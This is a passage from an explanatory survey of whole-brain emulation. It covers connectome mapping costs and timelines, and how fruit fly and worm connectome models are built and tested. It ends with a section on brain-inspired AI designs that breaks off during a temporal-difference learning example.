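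Better software has begun to reduce this work. Google's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, learned what real neurons look like from thousands of correctly traced ones, and it rejects joins that would produce an implausible shape. Schons reports that it reduces human proofreading by a factor of about 80, which would still leave 35 million hours of proofreading for a mouse brain. The nonprofit E11 Bio is trying to make the tracing easier by giving each neuron its own combination of proteins, which dyes reveal as a colour code. Software could match two fragments by colour even if it lost the branch between them.

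### How much of any brain researchers have mapped

The first connectome, that of the worm, appeared in 1986 after 15 years of work. The researchers had planned to trace the neurons by computer, but their machine had 64 kilobytes of memory, so they printed the images and followed each cell by hand with coloured pens. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* dates the first insect connectome, that of a fly larva with 3,000 neurons, to 2023, and the first connectome of an adult fly brain to 2024.

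Two larger maps followed in 2026. In June, a team led by laboratories at Harvard and Princeton published a map of the adult fly's brain joined to its nerve cord, which does the job of a spinal cord. The nerve cord controls the legs and wings, so a map without it does not show how signals from the brain become movement (SciTechDaily, *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*). In September, Google and Janelia published a map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls it the largest brain map to date, and Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* quotes Google's figures of over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. The fly's synapse count is less settled than its neuron count. The survey gives about 50 million synapses for the brain alone, while International Business Times reported more than 300 million.

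The next complete connectome should be that of the larval zebrafish. Schons expected it in 2026, but researchers were still building it in September, according to *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*, a Portuguese-language article on the fly map.

The largest dense reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue covers one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons, and software detected 523 million synapses in it, but people had proofread only a small fraction of the neurons by the time of the survey. Another team has imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex, or 0.00007 per cent of a human brain, and fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Google's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds* describes a project to map the mouse hippocampus, which makes up 2 to 3 per cent of the brain.

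Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 (in 2025 dollars) for the first worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Mammalian neurons cost much more. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents.

### Fitting, running and testing the model

Fitting uses the map and the recordings to adjust the model's parameters until its neurons behave like the recorded ones. Schons estimates that even a fairly simple model neuron has 100 to 10,000 parameters, counting its synapses, so a model of the fly's brain would have between 14 million and 1.4 billion. If the recordings are short or cover only some of the cells, many settings will fit them equally well, and most will predict incorrectly what the recordings left out.

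The best data come from recording and mapping the same animal, because individuals differ, but this is rarely done. Teams at Harvard, Janelia and Google needed hundreds of attempts to record about 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish and then scan its brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. The mouse cortex sample also combines recordings with a map, but it covers a small part of the brain.

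Once the parameters are set, the model needs a body. A program has to turn light, touch or smell into signals for the sensory neurons, and turn the output of the motor neurons into muscle contractions. Since moving changes what an animal senses, signals have to travel both ways between the neurons and the body. The survey reviewed a version of OpenWorm, a volunteer project begun in 2011, in which the simulated neurons moved the worm's body but received no signals back from it.

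Finally, researchers compare the running model with the living animal. They can check whether it predicts recordings not used for fitting, whether it behaves like the animal, and whether silencing a neuron has the same effect in both. The field has no agreed standard for these tests, and passing the easiest ones does not mean much. In 2024, for example, Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained ordinary artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks predicted the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds, although they did not model the biology of the cells. Silencing a neuron is a harder test, because there is no reason to expect a model that has only learned which activity usually follows which to predict the effect correctly.

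### A minimal emulation can still be wrong

The survey's minimum standard for an emulation requires nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, distinct cell types, neuron models at least as detailed as point neurons, and the time scale of spikes. All five requirements concern how researchers build the model, not whether it behaves correctly. A model with the complete fly connectome, labeled cell types, and the same arbitrary strength for every synapse could meet them all even if its neurons all stopped firing or all fired at once.

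The requirements also leave out learning and the chemicals that change how neurons respond. Schons sets a higher standard in his essay, where he argues that any viable emulation must include changes in the wiring, certain cells other than neurons, and signals such as hormones. He says no existing model has all of these.

### What forty years of the worm's wiring left out

The same connections can produce different behaviour if their strengths differ. Suppose 20 synapses on one neuron are active at the same moment, and the neuron's voltage has to rise by 20 millivolts before it spikes. If each synapse adds 0.5 millivolts, the voltage rises by 10 millivolts and the neuron doesn't spike. If each adds 1.5 millivolts, the voltage rises by 30 millivolts and it does. The map could look the same in both cases, because an electron microscope shows the size of a synapse but not most of the molecules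 that determine its strength.

Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the roughly 300 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, and have added about ten more connectomes from individual worms. Any modern laptop could run a model of the worm's nervous system, but nobody has produced a convincing emulation. The connectomes lack much of the information such a model needs.

The 1986 map combined parts of five worms and didn't measure how strong their synapses were. In 2019, Steven Cook and colleagues estimated each synapse's strength from its size, measured by the number of sections it spanned. Individual worms also differ more than biologists once thought. Up to 40 or 50 per cent of synaptic connections can vary between two worms of the same age and sex.

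**Cell properties.** To learn how a neuron responds to a given current, researchers have to cut the worm open and attach an electrode to the cell, so they have done this for only a few neurons. OpenWorm filled some of the gaps with data on ion channels from other species. For BAAIWorm, a newer model published in 2024, researchers checked five neurons against such measurements and assigned properties to the rest according to their function.

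**Neuromodulators** are chemicals that can spread beyond a single synapse and change the responses of many neurons. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, one family of neuromodulators, and biologists have identified 461 pairings of a neuropeptide with a receptor that detects it. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often did not follow the routes the wiring suggested, partly because neurons also communicate outside their synapses. None of the worm models reviewed in the survey includes neuropeptides.

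**Plasticity.** Worms can learn, so their synapses or cells must change. Because imaging destroys the tissue, a connectome captures each synapse at only one moment, which isn't enough to work out the rule by which it changes. Most models keep every synaptic strength fixed.

Recordings could supply some of this information, but the worm is hard to record. Its head swings nearly twice its width every second as it crawls, and its body bends into loops that tracking software cannot follow. One of the largest datasets, from Atanas and colleagues, covers about 150 head neurons in some 60 moving worms. It totals about 1,000 minutes, at 1.7 measurements a second. Simeon's team estimated that extending their predictions from about 20 time steps to 180 (two minutes) would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

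BAAIWorm shows how far modellers have got with the available data. It divides each neuron into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long, gives the worm 96 muscles, and connects brain, body and surroundings in both directions. The simulated worm moves towards food in a realistic zigzag. But the model has only 136 neurons, about 45 per cent of the worm's total, and the survey requires nearly all of them. Its makers chose the synaptic properties by searching for values that reproduced recorded activity, and other values might have done so equally well.

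The worm is good evidence that a wiring diagram is not enough to emulate a brain. Critics often cite it as evidence that emulating larger brains is hopeless, but it is weaker evidence for that, because the tools for measuring most of the missing properties are recent. Nobody had used optogenetics in worms before 2005, for example. The worm may also be unusually difficult to emulate, since it relies heavily on chemical signals outside synapses and few of its neurons spike. Models based mainly on wiring have had some success with the fly. In 2023, researchers proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. If a model built from those data still failed, the case against emulation would be much stronger.

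### From fly to mouse to human

The cost of imaging a brain depends mainly on its volume. A mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly, but its brain has about 10,000 times the volume, because each neuron and its connections take up about 20 times as much space. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, one cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ points (100,000 along each side), and storing one byte for each takes a petabyte. The table applies this calculation to whole brains. Its recording rates assume 200 measurements per neuron per second, and its costs assume $100 per neuron, the price researchers have reached in small animals.

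| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Brain volume in cubic millimetres | 0.04 | 420 to 460 | 1 to 1.5 million |
| Image data | 40 terabytes | About 450 petabytes | 1 to 1.5 million petabytes |
| Measurements per second | 28 million | 14 billion | 17 trillion |
| Cost of a map at $100 per neuron | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
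| Price per neuron for a $1 billion map | $7,000 | $14 | 1 cent |

The full survey's storage figures are about twice as large, which is what two bytes per point would require. Compression could reduce the storage needed by a factor of up to 128.

In 2023, Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* set out a plan for mapping a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes. As Schons summarises it, the project would take up to 17 years. Imaging would take 20 microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million, while proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. A human brain has more than 2,000 times the volume, so imaging it in five years would take over 40,000 microscopes.

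Schons now thinks a mouse map is possible in about five years for $100 million, thanks to expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER. PATHFINDER alone would not bring the cost that low, because an 80-fold saving on $1,000 per neuron leaves $12.50 per neuron, or about $875 million for the whole brain. The $100 million figure requires the other methods to work at scale too, and elsewhere in the essay he puts the cost of the first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions.

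Cheaper maps would not solve the recording problem. Nobody expects to record a whole mammalian brain soon, so researchers would have to predict what each neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules. They could record neural activity and map the brain in the same small animals, then train a model to predict the activity from the map. They would test the model on animals left out of the training, then apply it to a mouse. Schons calls this approach speculative, and rules learned from fish may not hold in mammals, but researchers could check the predictions in the parts of the mouse brain that they can record.

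### When an emulation might arrive

Schons thinks scientists could accurately emulate a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a larval zebrafish's, within three to eight years (2029 to 2034) for around $100 million. This is plausible because the fly's wiring is fully mapped, recordings already cover most of the zebrafish brain, and existing computers can run models of this size. The main uncertainty is how much molecular detail an accurate model needs, which researchers won't know until they try.

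If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He warns that both could easily cost ten times more, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. The human estimate also assumes that prices will keep falling. He estimates that scaling up the methods he expects for the mouse would cost about $100 billion for the first human connectome alone.

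The Allen Institute gave similar dates in May 2026, with fly and zebrafish emulations in three to eight years and a human one "likely a few decades away". Its article isn't independent confirmation, because it reported on the same survey and quoted Schons and Anton Arkhipov, an Allen Institute researcher who co-wrote the survey. Another co-author, Philip Shiu, holds equity in Eon Systems, a company working on brain emulation. The dates are based on conversations with experts and on trends, and people who work on emulation may be more hopeful about it than other neuroscientists.

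Some organisations have more ambitious targets, but these are for brain maps rather than working emulations. E11 Bio hopes to make whole mouse connectomes feasible in the coming years. The US National Institutes of Health began a programme in 2023 to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

Past projects give some reason for caution. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, and the European Union later pursued related goals through the Human Brain Project, with a budget of about €1 billion over a decade. The two projects produced useful tools and data, but no emulation of a whole rodent brain.

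AI could speed up the work, as it already has for neuron tracing. Schons doubts that it will shorten the whole process as much, because researchers must still prepare tissue, run microscopes and wait for chemical reactions, and a delay in one step holds up the next. He also expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, so it would work like a human brain in general but wouldn't have any particular person's memories or personality.

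## What simulations of the fruit fly's wiring have shown

Forty years after researchers mapped the worm's wiring, nobody has produced a convincing emulation of the worm. The fruit fly is a better test of how much a modeller can do with a connectome, because its circuits differ little from one fly to the next and researchers can switch chosen neurons on or off in a living fly to check whether a model is right.

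Since 2024, models built from the fly's connectome have correctly predicted what many of its neurons do. Simulated flies have also walked, flown and appeared to play video games. The walking flies got more public attention than the predictions, but they are harder to learn from, because a program trained to produce realistic walking can succeed even when connected to a model of a different animal's brain.

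### The maps and the nerve cord

Most of the models start from the FlyWire project's map of an adult female fly's brain. According to FlyWire, the version published in 2024 has 139,255 proofread neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, gives the human proofreading time as 33 person-years.

The male map, which Berg, Beckett and colleagues published as *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026), took 44 years of human labour. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, whose researchers helped make the map, reports that it contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* gives 124 million synaptic connections. That is more than twice FlyWire's figure, partly because the male map includes the nerve cord and probably also because the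 teams detected synapses differently. Male and female flies share about 95 per cent of their brain cells, so a model built from one sex's map should mostly apply to the other.

The FlyWire map includes the neurons that move the mouthparts but stops at the neck, so anyone using it to simulate walking has to invent the brain's connection to the legs. The neck is intact in the male map. "It basically lets us get from eyes to legs in one go," Greg Jefferis, one of the project's leaders, told Janelia.

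The June 2026 map of the female fly's brain and nerve cord suggests that a brain-only model of walking leaves out most of the circuitry involved. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that most neurons controlling a body part get their strongest input from sensory neurons in the same part. Weaker long-range connections link these local loops to one another and to the brain. Rachel Wilson of Harvard, one of the researchers, compared the earlier maps to "a brain in a vat". Her team estimated each neuron's influence by simulating how signals would spread through the wiring, so experiments still have to confirm the results.

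### A whole-brain model with one fitted number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tested how much they could predict from little more than the wiring. They modelled each of the 127,400 neurons in an earlier version of the FlyWire map as an identical leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which rests at −52 millivolts, spikes at −45, and stays silent unless it receives input.

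The neurons in the model differ only in their connections. Software had predicted from the microscope images which chemical each neuron releases. Shiu and colleagues treated neurons that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and all others as excitatory. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses times 0.275 millivolts, positive if the connection is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory.

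In the model, a spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to reach the receiving neuron, where it pushes the voltage up or down in proportion to the connection's strength. The push fades within a few milliseconds, before the voltage can fully respond, so by the model's equations a spike arriving through 50 excitatory synapses raises the voltage by only about 2 millivolts. Four such spikes arriving together would be enough to raise the voltage the 7 millivolts from rest to threshold.

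Shiu and colleagues fitted only the constant and took the other numbers from earlier experiments and models. They chose it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons spiked 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 reached about 80 per cent of its maximum firing rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the tube through which the fly feeds. The model's response to sugar was therefore partly built in, so its other predictions are better evidence.

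To make a prediction, they drove a few chosen neurons with random spikes, ran the model 30 times for one simulated second each, and recorded which other neurons spiked. Driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 200 spikes a second activated 455 of the model's 127,400 neurons. They activated the 200 most active of these one at a time to see which could make MN9 spike. They also silenced each one while driving the sugar-sensing neurons, to see which were necessary for MN9 to spike.

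Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond, and that eight can activate MN9. Five of the ten are necessary for a normal response to sugar, and the model identified three of those.

The model also predicted previously unknown effects. One group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, responds to low concentrations of salt, and researchers had thought it attracted flies. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding unless the sugar signal was strong. Shiu and colleagues found the same when they activated the neurons with light in living flies. The flies became less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar water but still extended it to strong sugar water.

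Researchers also tested the model on a separate circuit, for which nobody had adjusted the constant. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae can make the fly groom, and both connect directly to a neuron called aBN1, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate aBN1, although the synapse counts alone might suggest that both would, and recordings from living flies matched the prediction. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's effect, but nobody has yet tested this in a fly.

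As a check, Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths at random. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real strengths, but in one run out of 100 with the shuffled ones. The comparison slightly favored the real wiring, because they had chosen the constant to suit it and did not choose a new one for each shuffled version. Even so, adjusting that one constant could hardly have produced the predictions about grooming.

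### What the 95 per cent measures

People often describe this model as 95 per cent accurate. The figure probably comes from one experiment, in which Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched for movement of the proboscis segment that MN9 controls.

| | Segment moved | Segment did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 types | 1 type |
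| Model predicted no movement | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. Because most neurons have nothing to do with this movement, answering "no" every time would have been right about 92 types, or 87 per cent. The model's positive predictions are more informative. Ten of the 11 were correct, so the model found ten of the 14 types that cause the movement.

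Shiu and colleagues report 91 per cent agreement across the 164 predictions they could check. Without the 106-type experiment, agreement is 84 per cent. The paper also gives two figures of about 95 per cent, which measure how often the model's predictions stayed the same when they raised the constant by 30 per cent or weakened inhibition. The predictions are mostly yes-or-no answers about feeding and grooming, and Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's firing rates to be accurate, so none of these percentages measures how much of the fly's behaviour the model reproduces.

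The model's errors seem to come from features of the brain that it leaves out. A neuron type called Phantom triggers feeding in living flies but not in the model. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, so in a fly it may work by lifting that neuron's inhibition of the feeding circuit. In the model every neuron starts out silent, so there is no inhibition to lift. The model also failed on a type called Usnea, which seems to act through neuropeptides that the model doesn't include.

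The assumption about glutamate also matters, because about a quarter of the fly's neurons release it and it can excite some cells and inhibit others. When Shiu and colleagues made it excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the rate of false alarms in the 106-type experiment rose from 1 to 16 per cent.

### Training the properties that the map leaves out

Shiu and colleagues gave every cell the same electrical properties, since the connectome doesn't include them. Another approach is to guess what a circuit does and have a computer search for electrical properties that make it do that.

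Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modeled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Neurons of the same type share the same properties, and the strength of a connection is its synapse count multiplied by a factor that depends on the two neuron types it links. This left 734 unknown parameters, compared with more than a million without the connectome.

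They found values for these numbers by gradient descent, training the model to detect which way things were moving in video clips. A small trained network, the decoder, estimated the motion using only the activity of the model's neurons at the current instant. Detecting motion requires comparing different moments, so the simulated neurons had to make that comparison.

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the model without using recordings from flies, so they could use those recordings to test it. They compared the ten best versions with results from 26 earlier studies. Experiments had shown whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark, and the typical prediction of the ten models was right for all 32. The models also correctly identified the fly's main motion-detecting cells, called T4 and T5, and predicted that the cells providing their input do not detect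 motion.

Predicting neural activity accurately required both the real wiring and training on the task. Models with the real wiring but random values for the unknown parameters still predicted responses to light and dark correctly, but did poorly on the direction of motion. Models trained on the task but given only which cell types connect predicted neural activity poorly.

A model could do the task well and still have the wrong mechanism. One kind of T4 cell responds to upward motion in living flies. In some of the 50 models this cell responded to upward motion, in some to downward motion, and in others to no particular direction. The upward group did best on the task, but its average error was only 0.4 per cent lower than that of the downward group. A single recording from the cell would show which group is right, and which models are right about two of the cells that feed into it.

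Other recordings have been less favourable to models of this kind. According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, Thomas Clandinin and Timothy Currier of Stanford found in 2025 that models often predict correctly whether a cell prefers light or dark spots but get finer details wrong. Many models assume, for example, that a large neuron responds to a proportionally large part of the visual field, but this was not true in the flies. Cell types with similar connections did not necessarily respond alike either. Clandinin thinks such simulations give a "sketch" of what a brain area does but are not reliable for individual cells.

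### Giving the model a body

Neither of these models controls a body. To produce behaviour, researchers connect a brain model to a simulated body in a physics program. Two detailed fly bodies are available, NeuroMechFly and one that Srinivas Turaga's group at Janelia published in *Nature* in 2025. The Janelia fly walks and flies under the control of an ordinary artificial neural network. Turaga told The Transmitter that he hopes to replace this network with one based on the connectomes of the brain and nerve cord.

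In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain and released a video of the brain controlling a virtual fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the emulation covered more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses and that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. The code Eon had published for the brain was based on Shiu and colleagues' 2024 model. Eon had not released the new part, which connected the brain to the body.

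Without that part, nobody outside the company can tell how much the brain contributes. The Decoder contrasted Eon's approach with earlier projects that used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to raise a score. But The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning, to connect a published connectome, a published model of part of the visual system and the NeuroMechFly body. Turaga said that any random network connected this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, partly agreed, accepting that the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggesting that it be called a digital twin or an embodied model.

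*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fully describes a similar system, FlyGM. It uses the Janelia body and the FlyWire connectome, with connection strengths fixed by the synapse counts. Almost everything else comes from training. A trained encoder compresses 1,253 measurements, including joint angles, touch, simple vision and the path the fly should follow, into 32 numbers and feeds them to the sensory neurons. A trained rule, with adjustable settings for each neuron, determines how the neurons respond. A trained decoder turns the activity of the output neurons into 59 commands for the body. FlyGM first learned to copy a conventional network that could already walk, and then improved through reinforcement learning.

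Jin and colleagues compared the real wiring with alternatives, which Eon had not done. The table gives the average error in the fly's orientation during the sharpest turn in their comparison.

| Controller | Error in degrees |
|---|---|
| FlyGM with synapse counts and signs | 8.3 |
| FlyGM with all connections equal | 11.0 |
| Connectome with its connections randomly rewired | 13.6 |
| Conventional network | 13.9 |
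| Completely random connections | 125.4 |

The rewired and random versions also had equal connections, so the fair comparison is with the second row. The real wiring's advantage over the rewired version then shrinks from 5.3 degrees to 2.6, but the real wiring was better at every speed and turn tested. The fly's connectome seems to be a good starting point for learning to control a fly's body.

But FlyGM is poor evidence that the connectome works in the model as it does in a fly. Jin and colleagues treated glutamate as excitatory, an assumption that made several of the feeding model's correct predictions wrong. Training compensated for any connections with the wrong sign, and the simulated fly still walked well. The FlyWire map also has no nerve cord, so the trained decoder has to replace all the circuits that normally turn the brain's commands into leg movements.

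### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* that a simulated fly's ability to walk proves little. They connected the Janelia fly body to the connectome of *C. elegans*, a legless worm.

The fly's body has 148 sensors that measure the angles and movements of its legs and trunk. Brunton and colleagues mixed these signals at random and fed them into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of what each neuron detects in a real worm. The signals then spread through the worm's 302 neurons, whose connection strengths were fixed based on synapse counts. Another network reduced the activity of the worm's motor neurons to 16 numbers and converted these into forces on the fly's six legs. Reinforcement learning adjusted only this last network, until the legs moved like those of real flies on film.

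The simulated fly walked realistically, with the right joint movements and leg coordination. But a real fly uses more motor neurons for its legs alone than the worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues called the model scientifically meaningless.

It works because the worm's neurons only have to pass information along. As the legs swing, their sensors produce a rhythmic signal, and the worm's neurons fluctuate in time with it. The motor neurons therefore carry a scrambled record of where the legs are, and the trained network learns from it which forces should come next. Engineers have long used this method, called reservoir computing, with random networks in place of a brain. Brunton and colleagues thought a random network would have worked as well as the worm's.

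However, they did not try one. The journal *eLife* published three reviewers' reports with the paper. One reviewer agreed that the criticism of claims about "uploading" was justified, but wanted to see the worm's connectome shuffled, or replaced by a random network or a simpler system. The reviewer also pointed out that imitating a short stretch of walking may be an easy task, in which case success would mean little even for a model built entirely from biological data.

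The other two reviewers doubted that the result was as meaningless as claimed. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so their nervous system can produce rhythms, and the trained network may have used a real one. If so, the trick might fail for behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight. One of them also asked how anyone would have known the model was bad if it had contained a fly's brain instead of a worm's.

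Brunton and colleagues still think a meaningful virtual animal is possible if two conditions are met. The model's inputs and outputs must correspond to the animal's real sensors and muscles, which means identifying thousands of sensory and motor neurons in the fly's connectome. Modellers must also work closely with experimenters so that the model makes testable predictions.

The problem became more visible in September 2026, when the release of the male connectome led to a wave of online videos showing fly brains playing Beat Saber, Doom and Minecraft, and controlling a robot. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not contain a full loop from sensing to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly said it had trained on one piece of music and could not play others, so it was hardly using what it saw. In other cases, people had put a flexible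 trained network on top of the connectome, or had used training to change the connectome itself. Mineault enjoyed the videos but thought the connectome was "beside the point" in such projects.

### Tests that separate emulation from imitation

Realistic behaviour cannot show on its own that a model is an emulation, but the fly experiments suggest several tests that come closer.

The simplest test is to replace the wiring and repeat the training with the same effort. If a shuffled connectome, a random network or a worm's brain does equally well, the fly's connectome did not produce the result. A stricter test removes the brain and connects the sensors directly to the trained decoder. Passing such a test is necessary but not sufficient. FlyGM's real wiring performed better than its rewired version, but this may be because the real wiring is easier to train, rather than because signals flow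 through it as they do in a fly.

Modellers can also limit what the trained parts do. Lappalainen and colleagues gave their decoder too little information to detect motion without the simulated neurons. The sphinx's decoder had no such limit, and all the learning took place in it.

The test that is hardest to pass by merely imitating a fly's behavior is to interfere with the same neuron in the model and in a living animal. This test also answers the reviewer's question about a bad model with the right brain in it. If silencing a neuron stops the simulated fly from walking but has no effect on real flies, the model is wrong, even if it walked well before. Researchers should make their predictions before the experiment and compare the score with what someone could achieve without a model, for example by always answering "no".

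Another test is to put the model in situations it was not trained for. A fly's brain handles feeding, grooming, courtship and escape with one set of connections. An emulation should do the same without a new decoder for each behavior. The Beat Saber fly could not handle a second piece of music.

| Model | Fitted or trained parts | Comparison with other wiring | Checks against living flies |
|---|---|---|---|
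| Shiu and colleagues | One constant | Shuffled strengths almost always failed | 164 predictions, 91 per cent correct |
| Lappalainen and colleagues | 734 numbers and a decoder | Less detailed wiring gave worse predictions | Recordings from 26 studies |
| FlyGM | Encoder, response rule, settings for each neuron, decoder | Rewired version steered less well | No tests of individual neurons |
| Eon Systems | Link between brain and body | None published | None published for the embodied model |
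| *The digital sphinx* | Decoder | None | Leg movements only |

The two models with the best evidence are the only two that don't control a body. They predict well which neurons take part in a few well-studied circuits, which is more than the worm's connectome has yielded in four decades. Neither has been shown to produce a fly's behaviour over minutes or hours, when hunger, neuropeptides and memory affect it. Adriane Otopalik, a neuroscientist at Janelia, told The Transmitter that the way connections change with experience is what "makes a brain a brain". All the published models in the table keep their connections fixed while they run, so they would fail any test of whether a simulated fly forms lasting memories by changing its synapses.

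The fly may also be easier than a mammal to simulate from its wiring. Mineault notes that flies' brains are much alike and that their wiring largely determines what their circuits do, while in the mammalian cortex much of what circuits do depends on learning. If so, one constant and a synapse count would predict less in a mouse than in a fly, even if the mouse's wiring were mapped just as completely.

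## Which findings about the brain have entered AI designs

Brain-inspired AI, unlike the fly models, borrows one feature of the brain and changes whatever doesn't suit the design. Researchers disagree about how much AI owes to the brain. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023), in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, call neuroscience "an essential driver of progress" in AI. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), at the AI company DeepMind, had made a similar case in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*. But Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, concludes that the brain inspired AI researchers only loosely and that ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience.

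### The artificial neuron

By the early 1940s, physiologists knew about thresholds, all-or-none spikes, and excitatory and inhibitory synapses. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts used these facts to define a simple unit that adds up its inputs and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. A unit with two inputs outputs 1 only if both are on when its threshold is 2, and if either is on when its threshold is 1. McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of these units could perform logical operations. They left out the cell's chemistry, its branches and the exact timing of its spikes.

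Their networks could not learn because the connections were fixed. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, which has adjustable connections and a rule for correcting its mistakes. If the perceptron outputs 0 when it should have output 1, the rule strengthens the connection from every input that was on, so the total will be higher next time. If it wrongly outputs 1, the rule weakens those connections. Synapses also change with experience, but Rosenblatt's rule works only if someone supplies the right answer.

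Almost every neural network still consists of units that add up weighted inputs and apply a simple function to the total, although the units now usually output graded numbers instead of all-or-none pulses. *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning* notes that Alan Turing's work on computation inspired McCulloch and Pitts, so this design did not come from biology alone.

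A single unit is also very limited. No perceptron of this kind can output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on and 0 otherwise. If each input alone is enough to reach the threshold, both together will exceed it. Adding a layer of units between the inputs and the output solves the problem, but engineers then needed a way to train that layer, and they did not get one from studying neurons.

### Networks for vision

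In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported recordings from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some neurons, which they called simple cells, responded to a pattern of light, such as a bar or edge, in one place. Others, which they called complex cells, responded to a similar pattern anywhere within a small area. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell combines the output of several simple cells.

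Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in 1980 in a network called the neocognitron, which alternates layers of S-cells and C-cells. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a similar network to read handwritten digits. Gershman calls their network the first practical convolutional network.

In a convolutional network, many units apply the same small filter at different places in the image. If 10,000 units each covered their own patch of 5 by 5 pixels with separate connection strengths, the network would have to learn 250,000 numbers. With one shared filter, it has to learn only 25. Sharing also makes a shape learned in one corner of the image easier to recognise in another.

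Convolutional networks apply the same filters everywhere in an image. Gershman argues that this contradicts Hubel and Wiesel's finding that the receptive fields of simple cells, the parts of the visual field they respond to, ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across and varied in shape. The variety of shapes is weaker evidence than he suggests, because a convolutional network applies many different filters at each place. But Hubel and Wiesel also reported in 1974 that receptive fields get larger further from the centre of gaze, which does contradict the assumption that the same filters apply everywhere.

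Convolutional networks are still the clearest case of a specific finding about the brain shaping a successful design. Hassabis and colleagues trace several features of these networks to recordings from the visual cortex, including the layered structure and the pooling of neighbouring outputs. But the change that made training practical came from engineering, and a more faithful copy of the visual cortex could not have included it.

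### Temporal-difference learning

A program that learns from rewards often has to wait a long time for one, so it needs some way of telling which earlier situations were promising. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does this by comparing successive predictions. Let *V(s)* be the value of situation *s*, meaning the total reward the program expects from then on, with later rewards counting for less. When the program moves from *s* to a new situation *s′* and receives reward *r*, it updates the old value:

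*V(s)* ← *V(s)* + *α* × [*r* + *γV(s′)* − *V(s)*]

The discount factor *γ* makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate *α* determines how far the value moves. The quantity in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the old prediction and one made a moment later, when the program has more information.

Suppose a dog hears a buzzer, then sees a bowl, then gets food worth 10. It already gives the bowl a value of 10 but the buzzer a value of only 4. Let *γ* be 0.9 and *α* be 0.1. When the bowl appears after the buzzer, no food has arrived yet, so *r* is 0:

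prediction error = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5

new value of the buzzer = 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.5

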